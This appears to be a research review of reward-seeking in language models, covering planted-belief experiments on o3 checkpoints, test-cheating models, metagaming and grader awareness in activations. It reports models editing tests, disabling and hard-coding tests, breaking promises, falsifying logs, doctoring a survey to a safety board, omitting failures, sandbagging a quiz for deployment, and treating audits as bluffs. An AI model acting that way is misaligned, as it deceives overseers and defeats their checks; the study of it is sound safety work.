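The researchers chose coding because they most expected to find reward-seeking in it. Coding tasks offer clear clues about what a grader checks, and developers apply a great deal of reinforcement learning there. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

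### Why one planted belief misleads

A model that adopts its grader's preferred style may only be trying to help users, if it has inferred that they like the style too. Højmark and colleagues use the term "belief transfer" for when a model extends a belief about one party to another.

In their first trials, the researchers tested the method on three model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One was trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. Documents about a single authority changed every organism's style by roughly the same amount, whichever authority they named, so the measurement could not identify which one the organism was trained to please.

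The organisms' written reasoning showed why. One that aimed to please OpenAI's leaders had learned from the documents that an EU regulation required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leaders would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions. That inference is sensible, and a model could make it regardless of how it had acquired the belief.

The solution is to teach the model that the grader and users want opposite things. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. A model that serves users then has no reason to follow the grader's preference. Reading thousands of documents about comprehensions may also make a model more likely to use them, but both copies read about both styles, so this effect should largely cancel when the researchers compare them.

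Let f be a style, G the grader and D the opposing authority. The measure is the gap

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − logit R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where R is the share of answers in which a copy uses style f, and logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the other authority. A gap of zero can mean that the model ignores both, that it gives them equal weight, or that the documents had no effect.

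The researchers use logits because a plain difference in percentages understates changes near the ends of the scale. Suppose a model uses double quotation marks in 90% of its answers when its grader dislikes them and in 98% when its grader likes them. The difference is only 8 points, but the rate could have risen by at most 10. On the logit scale the gap is 1.7, the same as a rise from 50% to about 84%. The researchers also smooth the rates slightly, because a rate of exactly 0% or 100% would make the logit infinite. In their own summary of the work, Højmark and colleagues give the gap as a plain difference between rates.

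### Models built to please one party

The team tested the method on its organisms because it knew what they were aiming at, which nobody knows in advance for an ordinary model. It had made them from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The team placed the model in simulated offices where the authorities' wishes conflicted, told it to favour one of them, and kept the attempts in which it did. The team then had the model rewrite its reasoning in those attempts to remove the instruction and present pleasing that authority as its own aim, and trained the organism on the result.

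When asked directly whom they optimised for, the model organisms named their intended target in 99% of answers when it was the grader, 94% when it was the leadership and 82% when it was users. On new office tasks, each followed its target's wishes in about 70% of cases.

On short Python problems, the contrastive method correctly identified whom each of the three organisms was trained to please. For example, when the planted preferences of the grader and users were swapped, the grader-pleasing organism's use of list comprehensions changed by 81 percentage points. The results for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing organisms also held on three harder sets of coding tasks, but there the user-pleasing organism sided slightly with the grader on average.

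The researchers blame this organism, not the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, so training had to overcome that tendency. Earlier versions of the organism also kept falling back on OpenAI's ranking of instructions, which puts company policy above users' requests. More training with more varied data had been shrinking the grader's advantage. Compared with the original model, the organism had moved towards users on all four sets of tasks, as intended.

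These explanations are reasonable, but the failure still limits how the results can be interpreted. A model trained to please users can appear to side with the grader, so a positive gap in an unfamiliar model doesn't establish that the grader is its main target. The documents might also favour one authority in a way the researchers missed. Comparing two versions of the same model is safer, since a fixed bias in the documents affects both. The three organisms are also an easier test than a real model, because a small amount of imitation training probably gives a model only a shallow preference.

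### Four checkpoints of o3

The team then applied the method to four checkpoints from one capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They finetuned 36 models per checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions. They tested the models on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets involved a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitoring system, but the team scored only the style of the code.

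On average, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap in the grader's favour was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Coding tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tasks with a promise to keep | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
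| Tasks with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The rise was clear on two of the original four sets and doubtful on the others. On ethical dilemmas, the shift was probably away from the grader and toward users. Among the ten added sets, 20 of the 30 comparisons had a probability above 0.95.

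The gaps between the other authorities (users and leadership, for instance) stayed fairly flat, although the gap between users and EU law probably grew a little. The change seems specific to the grader, because if later checkpoints had become more responsive to any planted preference, these gaps should have widened too.

The researchers checked several more ordinary explanations. Later checkpoints write longer reasoning, but the pattern also appeared when the team compared answers of similar length. It also held when they used percentages instead of logits, and when they included garbled answers that the main analysis had left out. Long training might also make a model find it more plausible that graders care about style, and less plausible that company leaders do. To test this, the team asked the first and last checkpoints to rate the realism of the documents from 1 to 20. The last checkpoint's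 ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower for every authority, with no sign that the grader's documents had gained an advantage. The team considers this weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document it is reading may not reflect how much it absorbed in training.

These results come from one training run of one model family, and the checkpoints are not OpenAI's released o3. Each reported rate comes from a single finetuned model. The team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the final rates differed by only 4 points. But the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so the rates would probably have varied more with independent sets.

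### Promises and falsified reports

A model's preference for one style of quotation marks is harmless in itself. To see whether beliefs about the grader can also affect a model's honesty, the researchers wrote documents about jobs that an AI system can finish only by breaking a constraint. In one version, the grader rewards finishing by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards an honest admission of failure and the leadership wants the job finished.

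They tested the first and last o3 checkpoints on the task in which an agent must promise its supervisor never to use a tool, and then can't finish without using it. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise, out of about 300 attempts per rate.

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
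| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The last column applies the formula above to the rounded rates, without the smoothing. For the late checkpoint,

ln(0.87 / 0.13) − ln(0.09 / 0.91) = 1.90 + 2.31 ≈ 4.2,

and for the early one,

ln(0.40 / 0.60) − ln(0.24 / 0.76) = −0.41 + 1.15 ≈ 0.75.

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late checkpoint and by about 2 at the early one.

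The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing changed little. The opposite belief nearly stopped the behaviour, even though the documents in that version described leaders who wanted the job finished. This is hard to explain by zeal alone, because a model that cared only about finishing would have kept breaking its promise. Zeal could still explain the result if the documents had changed what counts as a finished job, but they described the honest agent as admitting failure.

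In one run the researchers picked by hand, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership considers any broken commitment a failure, and then that its usual grader checks whether the tests pass. It then made the promise and broke it.

The early checkpoint's results are harder to interpret. Both sets of documents reduced its promise-breaking well below the original rate, even the set in which the grader rewards finishing. The researchers suspect that thousands of pages about honesty made it more honest in general, regardless of how they described the grader. That effect should apply to both copies, so the gap between them is still meaningful, but the 40% and 24% don't show how an early checkpoint would behave if only its belief about the grader changed. The late checkpoint read the same documents and stayed near its original rate when it believed that the grader rewards finishing,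 so either the general effect was weaker for it or its belief about the grader offset that effect.

A second test put the same models in a scenario where an agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator. Changing their beliefs about the grader again made a small difference early in training and a large one later. The evidence comes from only two scenarios, both very similar to situations in the documents, but it suggests that some of the model's honesty late in training depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

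### Models trained to cheat

If the gap measures reward-seeking, it should be larger in a model that has learned to exploit its graders. Redwood Research supplied two such models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Both had been trained on coding tasks graded by unit tests, with no check on how they passed, and had learned to edit the test files. Apollo and OpenAI had no part in training them, so they were a fairer test than the team's own model organisms.

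The table shows by how many percentage points each model's use of list comprehensions followed the grader on the short Python problems.

| Model | Average against the three other authorities | Against users only |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 33 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat | 86 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5, original | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to cheat | 15 | 7 |

The documents never mentioned test files or any other exploit. If the gpt-oss model had learned only to edit tests, it would have had no reason to start choosing list comprehensions when a grader liked them. The jump from 33 to 86 points suggests that training on exploitable tests taught it something more general about satisfying graders. Results on the other sets of coding tasks were mostly in the same direction, apart from Kimi's results on the promise task, which were too noisy to be useful.

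Kimi's result is closer to what we would expect from learned habits. It had also learned to cheat, but its coding style hardly followed the grader. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss model absorbed the training more deeply and reasoned about reward more openly, which fits the difference between the two models' results. Kimi's small gap may also have another cause. All the documents were about OpenAI, and the researchers acknowledge that OpenAI's leadership may mean little to a model from another company. The same could be true of OpenAI's grader.

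The comparison also doesn't show which part of the training widened the gap, because each cheating model differs from its original in all of its extra reinforcement learning, not just the reward for cheating. Training a third copy on the same problems, with tests it couldn't edit, would help separate these effects. If its gap also widened, ordinary training on unit tests would be enough to make a model follow its grader. That would support the approval hypothesis more strongly than a result that depends on rewarded cheating.

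### What comes to mind while coding

The contrastive method assumes that both planted beliefs influence the model. When asked directly, the o3 checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly and the other authority's preference most of the time. But when they wrote code, their reasoning mentioned the grader's preference far more often than anyone else's, and hardly ever mentioned the preferences of users, leaders or EU law.

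This weakens the defence against belief transfer. If a model remembers only that its grader likes double quotation marks, it could assume that users like them too. The team partly addressed the problem by repeating its analysis of the o3 run using only answers in which the model correctly recalled a planted preference. The average gap in the grader's favour still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each of the other authorities. But an answer needed to recall only one authority's preference to qualify. At most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers qualified on each of the ten added sets of tasks, so the comparison rests on a small and possibly unusual sample.

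The uneven recall may reflect a model's goals. Each of the three organisms recalled its own target's preferences best, at 93% to 97%. The organism that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership gave EU law's preference correctly only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the EU documents alone, it answered correctly every time, so the documents did not cause the errors. In a separate set of 312 answers about EU law, 18% recalled both preferences but still gave the leadership's. On this view, the o3 checkpoints reason about the grader because they have learned that it matters.

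A less interesting explanation is that a code grader is closer in meaning to code than a company's leaders are. As a model becomes a better programmer, anything related to programming may come to mind more easily. The researchers suggest testing this by comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, an authority even closer to code, but they haven't run that experiment. They point out that the gap also grew on the added tasks, which place the code within moral dilemmas, although the model was still writing Python in all of them.

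The team has so far applied the method only to coding style and two tests of honesty, none of which involves flattery. A comparable test in conversation would use documents to convince one copy of a model that graders reward agreement while users want frank criticism, and to convince a second copy of the reverse. If training on human feedback had taught the model to seek its grader's approval, the first copy should flatter more than the second.

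### The same test in the prompt

The researchers also tried simply stating the two opposed preferences in the prompt. They had to add an instruction to consider the authorities' wishes, because the models otherwise tended to ignore those wishes. With that instruction, both the early and late o3 checkpoints sided with the grader over users and over the leadership.

This version did not reproduce the rise over training. When the preferences appeared in the system's or the developer's message, the early checkpoint followed the grader more than the late one. When they appeared in the user's message, the gap against users grew from 56 to 69 points, but the gap against the leadership fell from 50 to 48. Five other tests that gave the model information about the grader also showed no consistent order among the checkpoints.

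The researchers think the prompt version is at fault. Metagaming, or reasoning about scoring and oversight from outside the task, increased over the same o3 run. It makes a model's final choice hard to trace to the stated preference. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions of any kind, which would shrink its gaps. The prompt version can also give fragile results. With the preferences in the user's message, OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5 favored the grader over the two other authorities by 19 and 40 points. After the researchers added one line hinting at a hidden purpose, the gaps became −9 and −5.

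A sceptic could object that the team trusts the version that gave the expected answer. The prompt version had passed a similar check, correctly identifying the targets of models that the team had instructed to please one authority. So both versions work on models with a planted target, but they disagree about the real training run. The team also revised its documents and training recipe many times before the results became reliable, and it admits that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the recipe doesn't suit it.

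The result on Redwood Research's models is the best reply to the sceptic. The prediction that models trained to cheat would follow the grader more didn't depend on any assumption about o3, and the method confirmed it on models the team hadn't trained. This supports using planted documents to compare a model before and after training. It is weaker support for the trend in o3, which depends on a single run and on the assumption that the documents affected the early and late checkpoints in the same way.

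## What models say and represent about their graders

Planted documents show what happens when researchers change a model's beliefs about its grader. Researchers can also check for signs that a model is thinking about its grader without intervening, by examining its activations or the reasoning it writes before it answers. This shows how often the model does so in ordinary training, but it is weaker evidence about motive, because a model may think about how its work will be checked either to please the checker or to do the job properly.

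### Metagaming during o3's training

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 during capabilities training, before any safety training. The word "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where a player might have a character avoid a door only because the player knows that the host likes traps. A model is metagaming if it reasons about oversight from outside the scenario, even if it never concludes that it is in a test and even if its guess about the grader is wrong.

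An automatic monitor read the model's reasoning at successive checkpoints and flagged metagaming on two groups of tests: hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses internally, and scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by falsifying a log to avoid a penalty. Metagaming became more common on both as training went on. The researchers also tracked a narrower kind of remark, that the scenario looked like a test of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). These remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% on the scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, although training had included no scenarios of that sort. They stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so the model wasn't adding a stock phrase about tests to everything it did.

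In transcripts that OpenAI published from a late checkpoint, the model reasoned in detail about how it might be graded. On an impossible coding task, it wondered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. While deciding whether to falsify a log, it guessed that a language model might score its answer for believability, or that a program might search the answer for keywords. In another scenario it wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". The researchers picked these examples, so the transcripts don't show how common such reasoning is.

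As training went on, the model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often, and it began using words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to mean whatever was checking its work from outside the scenario. It used "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety testing, and used it more often than "OpenAI". The researchers found these terms only by reading many transcripts, so a simple search for words like "grader" would have missed some of the reasoning.

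Longer reasoning can't explain why later checkpoints mentioned graders more often in the log scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the share of answers with metagaming rose steadily there, while the amount of reasoning per answer stayed about the same. Length could still have contributed in scenarios where reasoning did get longer.

Another comparison suggests that the reasoning responds to incentives. The researchers told the model that it was taking a test and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, a score below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the test rose significantly over training only in the first version. If the word "test" alone triggered this reasoning, it should have risen in both. The model may think about its testers when it has a reason to, or the first version may just be more puzzling and prompt more reasoning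 of every kind.

A critic on the forum LessWrong objected to the concept itself, arguing that whether the grading lies "outside" a scenario depends on what the prompt's writer had in mind. Two people could write the same task, one expecting the model to consider how it will be graded and the other not, and the model receives only the text. One of the study's researchers agreed that the field needs better definitions, but pointed to clear cases, such as a model that decides not to cheat because a monitor nobody had mentioned might catch it. The objection is strongest for prompts that ask about testing. It matters less for the trend, because the researchers applied the same monitor to the early and late checkpoints.

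### More thought about scoring, but little more cheating

Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the rate of successful reward hacking they observed across all the training environments stayed very low over this stretch of training. We might expect o3 to have cheated more if training had taught it to work out what its grader rewards and supply it.

The low count of exploits weakens the selection argument, which relies mainly on faulty tests. If o3 hardly ever exploited one, something else must have strengthened its reasoning about graders, perhaps the points a model earns honestly by guessing details the prompt leaves out. But the count includes only the exploits the researchers observed, so it may be too low.

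When the model misbehaved in the tempting scenarios, its reasoning never resembled the malicious character that appears in some cases of emergent misalignment. The researchers also ran two of the tests from Anthropic's study of reward hacking in production environments and found no misaligned answers. A rule-breaking character therefore can't explain the rise in metagaming. The result is weaker evidence about whether rewarded cheating creates such a character, because training had rewarded so little cheating.

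In one closely studied scenario, a model privately fills in a survey that will decide what powers it gets later. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. The misaligned action is to doctor the copy. Over training, the model reasoned more about who might be checking and considered a wider range of guesses about what the scenario rewarded. The rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but stayed high, with no significant net change.

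The talk about rewards may be commentary with no effect on what the model does, although an earlier study led by Schoen found that similar remarks in the released o3 ("This looks like a test of alignment") did affect how often it misbehaved. Alternatively, the model's guesses may have pushed it towards opposite behaviours. A model that thinks the scenario rewards cunning will doctor the copy, while one that suspects a hidden comparison of the two surveys will not. If training made both guesses more common, the overall rate of doctoring could stay the same. The approval hypothesis would be consistent with that result, but also with a rise or a fall.

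### From late training to release

The o3 that OpenAI released had gone through safety training after this stage. The effect on metagaming varied greatly between scenarios:

| Scenario | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task that can't be completed, with a chance to claim success | 62.1% | 58.3% | no figure given |
| Log with a reading over the limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
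| Quiz in which a high score leads to bad consequences for the model | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the log scenario, the misbehaviour and the metagaming almost disappeared together. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. They were still working on a way to tell which had happened.

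They also explain why safety training might leave metagaming in place, as it largely did on the coding task. Suppose a model wrongly guesses what a safety scenario rewards and gets a low score. It could raise its score by correcting the guess or by learning to act for the user's benefit, and correcting the guess may be the smaller change. In that case, the model learns which answer the grader wants in scenarios of that kind, but it still chooses answers by guessing what will be rewarded.

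The quiz is the most interesting row for the approval hypothesis because a model that misbehaves there deliberately does badly. A model that cared only about its score would answer as well as it could. According to the researchers, the released model's behaviour seems at least partly motivated by what a high score would mean for its deployment or capabilities. That looks more like a goal of staying deployed, one of the rival targets Redwood Research describes, than a wish for a high score. But the model might have taken the threat as a hint that the testers wanted a low score.

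Metagaming also occurs in ordinary use, but rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The rates aren't comparable because the samples come from different models. Both rates count only metagaming that appears in the models' written reasoning.

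### Awareness that models don't write down

Models probably attend to graders more than their written reasoning shows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that, on tests Apollo Research and OpenAI designed to draw out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports evidence from both the model's text and its activations. Early in training, the model sometimes speculated about what a grader would check on tasks that never mentioned grading. Most of these tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. Small cues, such as a bare machine with one usable application or unusually detailed instructions, may have prompted this speculation.

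Some of this speculation is hard to distinguish from diligence. While scheduling a social media post for a shop, the model listed what "the grader probably checks", and the list consisted of requirements the user had stated, which a careful assistant would also have checked. In a less innocent case, a user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed by the computer's clock. Instead of asking the user about it, the model guessed that the grader's clock might show an earlier date and reasoned about how to satisfy such a grader.

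Anthropic considers such cases concerning because they imply that the model, at that stage, prioritized appearing to succeed over actually succeeding. It found no clear instances of such open reasoning in the final model.

Anthropic's researchers looked for awareness of graders that the model never expressed in its text. They used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short text descriptions. They sampled tens of thousands of episodes from throughout the model's reinforcement learning and translated the activations at 50 random points in each. A classifier based on Claude then judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader or scoring rubric.

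In about 5% of the episodes, the researchers found signs of reasoning about grading that neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned. The signs appeared while the model was producing neutral code, unrelated reasoning and text addressed to users. The true rate could be higher, because 50 points are a small part of a long episode, or lower, if the tool or the classifier detects graders in unrelated activations. Anthropic has some evidence that the signs aren't just artifacts of the tool, but doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The 5% is also an average over training, so it may not describe the released model.

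Another classifier flagged 0.5% of all sampled episodes as ones where the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader instead of meeting the purpose of the task. That figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, so we can't conclude that the model was gaming the grader in a tenth of the episodes where it showed unspoken awareness of grading. Anthropic thinks many of the flagged cases may be fairly harmless.

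As with o3, thinking about graders didn't coincide with worse behaviour. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to summarise coding work that had partly failed, it left out important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. A model that was mainly trying to look successful would probably have left out more. But Opus 4.8 may have recognised the task as a test of honesty and reported the failures because it expected a grader to reward that.

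### What happens when researchers suppress the awareness

Frequencies can't show whether a model uses what it represents about its grader. Researchers can test this by steering the model's activations.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* summarises the June 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to this summary, probes of the model's activations showed that it represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to hack. This difference grew over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Steering against the model's representation of graders changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

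Weakening the representation lowered the model's reward, which suggests that the model was using it to score and that it wasn't just a by-product of reading so many tasks. The result doesn't show whether the model used it to exploit loose graders or to guess legitimate requirements that the prompt had left out, since both would raise the reward.

Steering can also lower a model's reward just by making the model worse in general. Anthropic ran into this problem in a related experiment on Opus 4.8, which studied the model's awareness of being tested rather than its awareness of a grader. The researchers subtracted three directions linked to test awareness while the model went through 200 scenarios from an automated audit. The model mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more. But subtracting unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving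 it, usually moved both measures the same way by smaller amounts. All the steering measurably degraded the model's output.

In the scenarios where steering changed Opus 4.8's behavior most, its reasoning often identified a concern that its answer then ignored or left out. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of tests may make the model somewhat more honest and thorough. If so, some of the good conduct that developers measure depends on the model's sense that someone is checking, as the approval hypothesis would predict. Ordinary conscientiousness could have the same effect, since people also take more care over work they know someone will inspect.

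### Reflexes and the pursuit of reward

The critic who objected to the concept of metagaming also doubted that models pursue reward in everyday use. The LessWrong exchange that followed in 2026 is the most direct debate between the approval hypothesis and the idea of learned habits. The critic distinguishes two behaviors that reward can instill. A "reward-instilled reflex" stays the same whatever the model learns in the conversation. In "flexible reward-pursuit", when one way of getting a high score stops working, the model looks for another.

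The critic's best evidence is stylistic. Claude Fable 5 has verbal tics that may come from training against a language model that judged its answers. If a user objects to them, Fable can explain accurately why they don't work on that user, and then it repeats them. A model trying to please the user should stop. The critic thinks nearly all the unwanted effects of reward training in routine use are like this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR, a testing organisation, had evaluated with its standard agent software, but the critic had worked with it almost daily and couldn't recall seeing it cheat.

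The tics are evidence against the idea that a model seeks the approval of the person in front of it, but not against the idea that it acts as though its training judge were still there. Suppose a judge in training rewarded a certain flourish. A user who objects to the flourish has told the model about the user's taste, not the judge's, so a model still aiming for the judge's favorable verdict would keep using it. The critic nearly concedes this in a footnote, noting that a judge that scored only the flourish would reward it whether or not it pleased anyone. An experimenter could test whether a model is aiming for the judge's verdict or repeating a habit by leading it to believe that the judge has come to dislike the flourish.

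The researcher from the metagaming study replied that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants. The researcher cited the contrastive belief results, in which planted documents about the grader changed o3's coding style and its willingness to break a promise, changes that a fixed reflex can't explain.

Some incidents in tests also look like flexible pursuit of reward. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test, and METR judged in August 2026 that they did so mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

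The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. The critic is already convinced that models adapt to their beliefs about graders on some tasks, and accepts that other users may regularly see cheating. The critic claims that models pursue reward on tasks that look graded and mostly don't elsewhere. The researcher called a version of this claim much weaker and more reasonable than the original post, and conceded that the field's tools and concepts are very crude.

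The critic finds Sol very good at discussing software design, a task with no obvious score, and infers that skills learned in graded training carry over to more tasks than the bad behavior does. The researcher doubts this because developers probably do train models on such tasks, using language models to grade the answers against rubrics that other models wrote. A model could then behave well in design discussions because its graders there were harder to fool.

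### A toy environment

Researchers from the metagaming project also shared a toy environment on LessWrong that produces adaptation on a small scale, without planted documents. A separate field in the prompt hints that the grader rewards something other than what the instruction asks for, as in the request for an odd number that o3 answered with 4. The researchers counted how often an early o3 checkpoint, a late one and the released o3 followed the hint.

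The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the other two, including when the researchers paraphrased the instructions. It also followed the hint when they renamed the reward field. When they wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is hard to read, the late checkpoint decoded it in its reasoning and then followed it, so the behavior was probably not a reflex tied to a familiar cue.

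The model's response to threats is harder to reconcile with the approval hypothesis. The researchers told it with increasing emphasis that they did not want it to follow the hint, then warned of audits, and finally said that people would review its reasoning whenever it followed the hint. The late checkpoint was somewhat sensitive to the likelihood of an audit, but it sometimes followed the hint in every condition. In some transcripts it convinced itself that the threat of review was a bluff. A model seeking the approval of whoever judged it should have cared about the reviewers, whereas one seeking a high recorded score could ignore them if the review came too late to change the score.

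The setting is so artificial, though, that the model may have treated each new line as a clue in a puzzle. The researchers acknowledge that they are measuring which interpretation the model leans towards, and that they can't assume it believes the threat in the prompt.

Another participant argued that only a model close to pure reward-seeking would take such obvious bait, since a model with a hidden long-term plan would avoid giving itself away. The researcher disagreed because this checkpoint hadn't yet gone through safety training, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from open misbehaviour. The released o3 followed the hint less. The researcher suspected that it often held back because it recognised the prompt as a test, but hadn't run the experiment that would show this.

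The critic's proposal that a task's appearance matters would also be easy to test, but so far it rests on anecdotes. When the critic gave a model a number to raise, the model fixated on it and found useless ways to raise it. When the critic instead supplied the scoring rubric as background reading, the results were much closer to what the critic wanted. Another reader thinks supervision matters more. That reader sees little misbehaviour while guiding an agent step by step, but once left an agent to work alone until a few hundred tests passed. The agent declared 15 of the tests impossible and disabled them, and wrote fixed answers for 10 others. Tasks that look graded are usually also long ones that an agent does alone, so we can't separate the two explanations from everyday experience alone.
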